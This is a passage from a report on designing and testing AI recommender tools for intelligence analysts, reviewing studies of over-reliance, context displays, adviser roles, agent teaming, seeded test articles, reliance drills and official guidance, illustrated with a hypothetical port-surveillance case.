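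McDermott and colleagues based the requirements in their guide on research, but they report no trial of a system built to meet them. They expect designers to interview at least three to five experts in each role before choosing requirements from the list. Some of the requirements also conflict with what an intelligence staff needs. For example, one requirement is to keep false alarms low, to help people calibrate their trust, but a staff that must not miss an article has to accept many false alarms.

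### Showing the situation before the recommendation

A recommender usually presents its choices to someone who hasn't looked at the situation herself. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested whether showing people the context first would help. They recruited 180 people online to play the commander of a spacecraft deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. A third saw only charts of the proposed landing. The rest first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and half of this group also had to answer questions about what they had seen. In each of ten scenarios, everyone made a decision, learned the AI's recommendation and decided again. The "AI" was a script that gave correct advice every time to half of the participants and 60% of the time to the others.

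When the advice was always right, the context improved people's first decisions. People with the context agreed with the script 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those without it. After seeing the advice, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. When the advice was wrong, people who had seen the context followed the advice less often, with the rate falling towards 40%. The effect of context was statistically significant (p = 0.0006).

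The experiment was unusually favourable to context, though. The script failed only in certain weather, and the context screens showed the weather, so participants had the clue they needed. The computer also told them, always correctly, whether conditions were safe for a landing. Even with this help, they followed the computer's advice about four times in ten when it was wrong. Intelligence staff seldom know beforehand which background fact would expose a bad recommendation.

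Srivastava and colleagues found no significant effect of the context on their trust questionnaire, although they state in their summary that it accurately calibrated people's trust. The context did change people's reliance, which matters more for the decision than trust does. People who saw the context also reported more effort and mental demand. Making people mark each landing chart "good", "bad" or "maybe" had no significant effect on their decisions and tended to make the task more demanding.

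For Maren, the software could open with a short page showing where the missile units last were, when last year's exercise took place, which quays can bear a launcher and how long the commander has left. An analyst who has just read the exercise dates is more likely to notice that a report of a launcher is a year old. The page should change as the situation does, because Maren will stop reading one that looks the same every morning.

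### Keeping unselected articles in view

A context page contains only what somebody thought to include. Duncan and colleagues, who criticised the "keyhole" view that search tools give, propose a display that also keeps unselected material in sight. The analyst would have what they call "ambient awareness", a general impression of what else is in the collection while she works on particular articles.

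On the Maren screen, this could be a strip beside the list that counts the week's articles by source and place. Suppose it shows that the list includes only one of the port authority's 12 notices and two of the 85 articles that mention the railway. The analyst could read the other 11 port notices in 22 minutes. The strip helps her notice what matching and ranking left out, including articles left out because of her own past clicks. Unlike reserving slots on the list for contrary articles, it adds nothing to her required reading. But it can't reveal an article that nobody collected.

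The strip should group articles by facts such as source, place and date. If it used the recommender's embeddings to sort them by subject, it could repeat the recommender's mistake and file the notice about Quay 4 under fishing. Duncan and colleagues did not test a finished display. The strip might distract people, or they might learn to ignore it. In a simple trial, two groups would get the same list but only one would see the strip, and researchers would count how many relevant articles each group found outside the list.

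### Judging before the AI does

The designs above give the analyst more information. Another option is to change the order, so that she makes up her own mind before she sees the AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs of this kind on 199 people, including one in which people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Srivastava and colleagues had everyone decide first, so their experiment doesn't show whether doing so helps.

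The idea works better for aircraft pictures or diagnoses than for a list. The Maren analyst can't judge 10,000 articles before the software selects any, and the selection is itself advice. But she can judge the selected articles without knowing their ranks. The software could show her the top 50 in random order with the scores hidden, then show her where her judgments differ from the ranking. If she finishes all 50, she loses almost nothing. If the briefing is moved earlier and she has to stop after 20, she will have read a random 20 of the 50 instead of the 20 the system rated highest.

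Before opening the list, she could also write down her current answer and what she would expect to find if it were wrong. This takes about five minutes and gives the staff a record of how the list changed her view, which they can use to measure the system's influence.

Having analysts judge first conflicts with one of the methods MITRE's guide recommends for using automation to help people take a wider view. In this method, called "seeding", the software provides an initial analysis to start their thinking, but that analysis could also anchor them. The guide's other two methods, suggesting further possibilities as the work progresses and pointing out alternatives near the end, are easier to combine with an independent first judgement.

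Preserving some unaided work has a longer-term benefit, because an analyst who only reviews a machine's choices gets little practice at making her own. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), based on interviews with six defence intelligence analysts, argues for AI that supports expertise without hindering its development.

### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

An AI adviser can present evidence without recommending an answer. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI adviser, using 20 short news items that people classified as business, entertainment or politics. The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser highlighted evidence for and against all three categories and marked two as likely, but did not choose between them. The devil's advocate highlighted only the evidence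 against the person's own answer, even when the AI agreed with that answer, and pointed to an alternative.

The 140 participants, recruited online, each worked with an AI in one role. The AI was either 90% or 65% accurate, and the researchers told participants which. People working alone got about 80% right. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's contribution.

With the accurate AI, people did best with the recommender. With the weaker AI, both alternatives led to less over-reliance than the recommender. Overall, the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but raised under-reliance, probably because it made people doubt correct answers. People were also reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was. Ma and colleagues suggest using the analyser when the AI is weak. It produced the highest accuracy in that condition, but its lead over the recommender was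 not statistically significant.

The study counts any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI also got that item wrong. The analyser and the devil's advocate never revealed the AI's choice, so participants could be counted as over-relying on advice they hadn't seen. With three categories, they could also be counted for choosing a different wrong answer from the AI's. The accurate AI was wrong about only two of the 20 items, so the over-reliance results in that condition depend entirely on those two. The measure still shows which role left people with more mistakes on items the AI got wrong, but it is less useful for explaining those mistakes.

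In the Maren example, the analyst kept 85 articles, of which 50 were relevant. If the software argued against all 85 and persuaded her to drop 14 of the 35 irrelevant articles and five of the relevant ones, over-reliance would fall from 25% to 15%, but under-reliance would rise from 17% to 25%. Precision would rise from 59% to 68%, and recall would drop from 50% to 45%. At 30 seconds per objection, she would also spend about 43 more minutes on the list. This is a poor trade when missing a relevant article is more dangerous than keeping an irrelevant one. The devil's advocate would be more useful if it challenged her conclusion once, before she sends it to the commander.

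Ma and colleagues also propose switching the AI's role according to its confidence in each case. The Maren software could recommend the top 50 articles, of which 80% are relevant, and give only arguments for and against the next 150, of which 13% are relevant. Similarity scores are a poor guide to confidence, so the switch should depend on the precision the staff has measured at each rank.

### Dividing the work with software agents

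When the software runs its own searches, the staff also has to decide who does which part of the job. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes standard patterns for this. It describes intelligence collection as choosing sources, then searching them for relevant items, then checking those items and linking them to hypotheses.

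In supervisory control, the machine does the work and the person monitors it. In phased autonomy, the person starts the work by hand and later passes it to the machine. Designers often overlook the handover between the two phases. Even when the machine works by itself, the person has to keep some attention on it to be ready to take over. An agent can run hundreds of searches while an analyst reads one article, so she can't follow them live. If an agent works on the Maren question overnight, its morning handover should include its search log and the leads it dropped.

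The researchers built a tool for trying out these patterns. In one scenario, somebody has spotted an unknown drone near a military site, and the user must decide whether it is most likely an attack, espionage or a false alarm. The user can work by hand, leave everything to simulated agents, or share the work with them. Van Diggelen and colleagues found the manual version slow and tedious. In the autonomous version, nobody could correct the agents' mistakes, keep them away from sensitive sources or guide them with experience and general knowledge. These are observations about the design, because the team had planned its experiments but not yet run them when it published.

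A sensible division of work for Maren would leave the choice of sources to people, because it involves legal authority and a source left out can't be recovered later. Agents could do the searching. Checking could be shared, with agents tracing copies of a story and the analyst deciding whether two witnesses are independent.

CISpaces, a tool from Alice Toniolo and colleagues, supports the last stage, when an analyst turns evidence into a conclusion. The analyst lays out evidence, assumptions and rival hypotheses as a network of arguments. The software prompts her with standard questions about each inference, such as whether a witness was in a position to know, and works out which conclusions can be accepted together. If "a resident saw a launcher" supports a missile move and "the vehicle was a crane" contradicts that report, the conflict stays visible until she resolves it. Toniolo and colleagues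 published an expert evaluation of the tool in 2023. Experts can judge whether such a method suits their work, but their opinions can't show that it makes conclusions more accurate. Building the network takes time, so the method suits a judgement about a ship's route better than sorting 200 articles.

### Testing the system and the people who use it

#### Known items in the stream

The staff can test the whole process by adding articles whose relevance it already knows. Suppose it writes 20 realistic items that bear on the Maren question and mixes them into the week's 10,000. The recommender lists 12 of them, and the analyst keeps ten. The software has found 60% of the test items, and the software and analyst together have found 50%. The staff can see that the recommender missed eight items and the analyst missed two, without reading the thousands of articles the recommender didn't list.

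The result is rough, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 81%. It may also be too high, because people who know the requirement tend to write items that resemble it, whereas the real port notice never mentioned missiles. Adapting genuine articles from an earlier deployment would reduce this problem. Sampling the unshown articles to estimate elusion takes far longer, but it can uncover kinds of relevant material that nobody thought to imitate.

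The staff can also use false items to test whether copies of one report get treated as independent sources. They might add one invented sighting and nine rewrites of it, then check whether the software groups them, whether the generated summary refers to "several sources", and whether the analyst looks for the original. These items need a hidden label so that the staff can remove them before they reach a report, a shared database or the data from which the recommender learns. The test is safer on a copy of an old collection, because one fake forgotten in a live requirement could mislead the commander.

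#### The analyst, the software and both together

Good scores for the software alone don't show that it helps analysts. Suppose the Maren analyst searches the same collection without the recommender for six hours and 40 minutes and keeps 55 articles, 45 of them relevant.

| | Kept | Relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% |
| Analyst alone | 55 | 45 | 82% | 45% |
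| Both together | 85 | 50 | 59% | 50% |

In this invented case, the recommender gave the analyst five more relevant articles and 25 more irrelevant ones. Whether the software is worth buying depends on what those five contain, so the test should also compare the answers to the PIR written with and without it. The same analyst can't work on the same collection twice, because she will remember it. Instead, each analyst could handle one old requirement with the software and another without it, with half of the analysts using the software first.

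It is hard to find enough analysts for this. Suppose half of analysts working alone find a crucial article, and the software raises that to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement at the usual significance level, a study with two separate groups would need about 39 analysts in each. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, reports that controlled experiments were less helpful than hoped, partly because few military staff are free to take part and partly because nobody knows what would have happened after a different decision.

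Dstl therefore recommends trying systems out in real working conditions, collecting users' views and repeating the process. It suggests giving users a short questionnaire on workload, the NASA Task Load Index, before the software arrives and at intervals afterwards. This approach is good for finding out whether a tool fits the work but much weaker for finding out whether it misses things, because analysts can't report on articles they never saw. Tests on old collections can help show what a tool misses, so a staff should run them as well as trials at work.

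#### Reliance drills

A reliance drill tests whether people catch an AI's mistakes by deliberately introducing some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) models the drill on the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own employees. An investigator chooses a mistake that is neither obvious nor trivial, assesses the risk and secretly impairs the AI's output. Someone who spots and rejects the mistake passes. Afterwards, the investigator checks for harm, explains the exercise to the person and, if necessary, offers a warning or training.

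The software might rank last year's launcher report first for the Maren analyst and label it "high relevance." If she cites it as current, she has relied on the ranking when she would have done better to check the date. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved more effectively alone. To judge whether she over-relies on the software, the staff therefore has to know how well she does without it. An analyst with half an hour for 200 articles may do better by trusting a flawed ranking than by ignoring it.

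A single drill is weak evidence about an individual analyst, because someone who accepts 25% of bad recommendations still has a 75% chance of passing. Their chance of passing five drills in a row is about 24%. An analyst who rejects everything will pass every time, so each drill should also include good recommendations that look doubtful.

Reliance drills have risks, which Hunter and colleagues discuss. They may make people anxious, lead them to rely too little on AI or push them towards unmonitored AI tools. Misleading output is too dangerous at any time in some settings, such as nuclear command, so drills for those settings belong in a separate training environment. The same is probably true of drills for live questions about where to send ships. Reliance drills are still a proposal. Hunter and colleagues describe experiments that could show whether they are worthwhile, but have not shown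 that they reduce over-reliance in practice.

#### After a model update

A test result applies to the version that staff tested. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) warns that a model built on data from one period may not produce relevant output later. The software itself can also change, as when a supplier replaces the language model, an engineer adjusts the query or the recommender learns from another month of clicks.

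The staff should keep an old requirement, its collection and its relevance judgements, and test each new version of the system on them before analysts get it. Someone should also read the relevant articles that the new version no longer shows, because comparing averages can miss these losses. Suppose the new version shows 63 of the 100 relevant Maren articles, where the old one showed 60. It may have gained nine articles and lost six, and the notice about Quay 4 may be one of the six. The collection will age, and scores on it will be too high once engineers have tuned the system to it, so the staff needs to add newly closed requirements.

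Analysts also need to be tested again when the model changes. They may have learned to skip the football reports that the old version recommended, but the new version may make mistakes that look more sensible. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require the supplier to announce any change, because otherwise the staff won't know when to test.

### What official guidance asks for

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute has studied how both analysts and decision-makers use AI. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the centre's report on human-machine teaming found that machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise large amounts of data. But the people who introduce it need to understand analysts' real working environments, because how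 analysts handle the output depends heavily on the setting. This effect of setting is a reason to doubt any design tested only on people recruited online.

The second report is CETaS's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, based on seven months of research across government in 2023 and 2024. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned it. It recommends presenting technical information in layers, so that any reader can understand the assessment and those who want more can find details of the system's performance and limits. On Maren, the commander's page might say that software chose most of the reading and found nothing on the launch sites, with the estimated recall in an annex. The software's role in choosing the reading must be stated on the commander's page, because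 busy decision-makers often read only the summary.

Dstl's guide sets out eight principles, including letting users help define how the organisation judges the system, asking where data came from and who had a reason to distort it, mapping how analysts work before automating any of it, and making systems transparent. The guide also says that AI can cut some decisions from days or weeks to minutes, but that analysts then spend part of the time saved working out how it reached its answer. The design choices described here also take time. Ten minutes on a context page, five on a written first judgement and 43 on objections would add nearly an hour to the Maren analyst's six hours and 40 minutes. These checks will not help if a staff buys a recommender to save time and then gives her no time to do them.

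American analytic standards apply whether or not an analyst used AI. Besides its rules on describing sources, ICD 203 requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives and say when their assessment has changed. A recommender can support each of these, for instance by keeping the evidence for repairs beside the evidence for a missile move, and by recording which articles arrived after the last assessment. The standards don't set a minimum recall for the search behind a report, so an analyst could reason carefully from a very incomplete list and still comply.

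The intelligence community's separate AI principles, from 2020, include transparency, accountability, objectivity and human-centred use. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) point out that agencies often struggle to put such principles into action. Their recommendations, written for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, cover early design through to maintenance and later technical updates, and they call these "a floor, rather than a ceiling". For a recommender, somebody still has to turn the principles into numbers, such as how many seeded articles the system may miss before the staff stops using it. The commander should help set that limit, because the acceptable number depends on how much harm a missed article could do to the ships.
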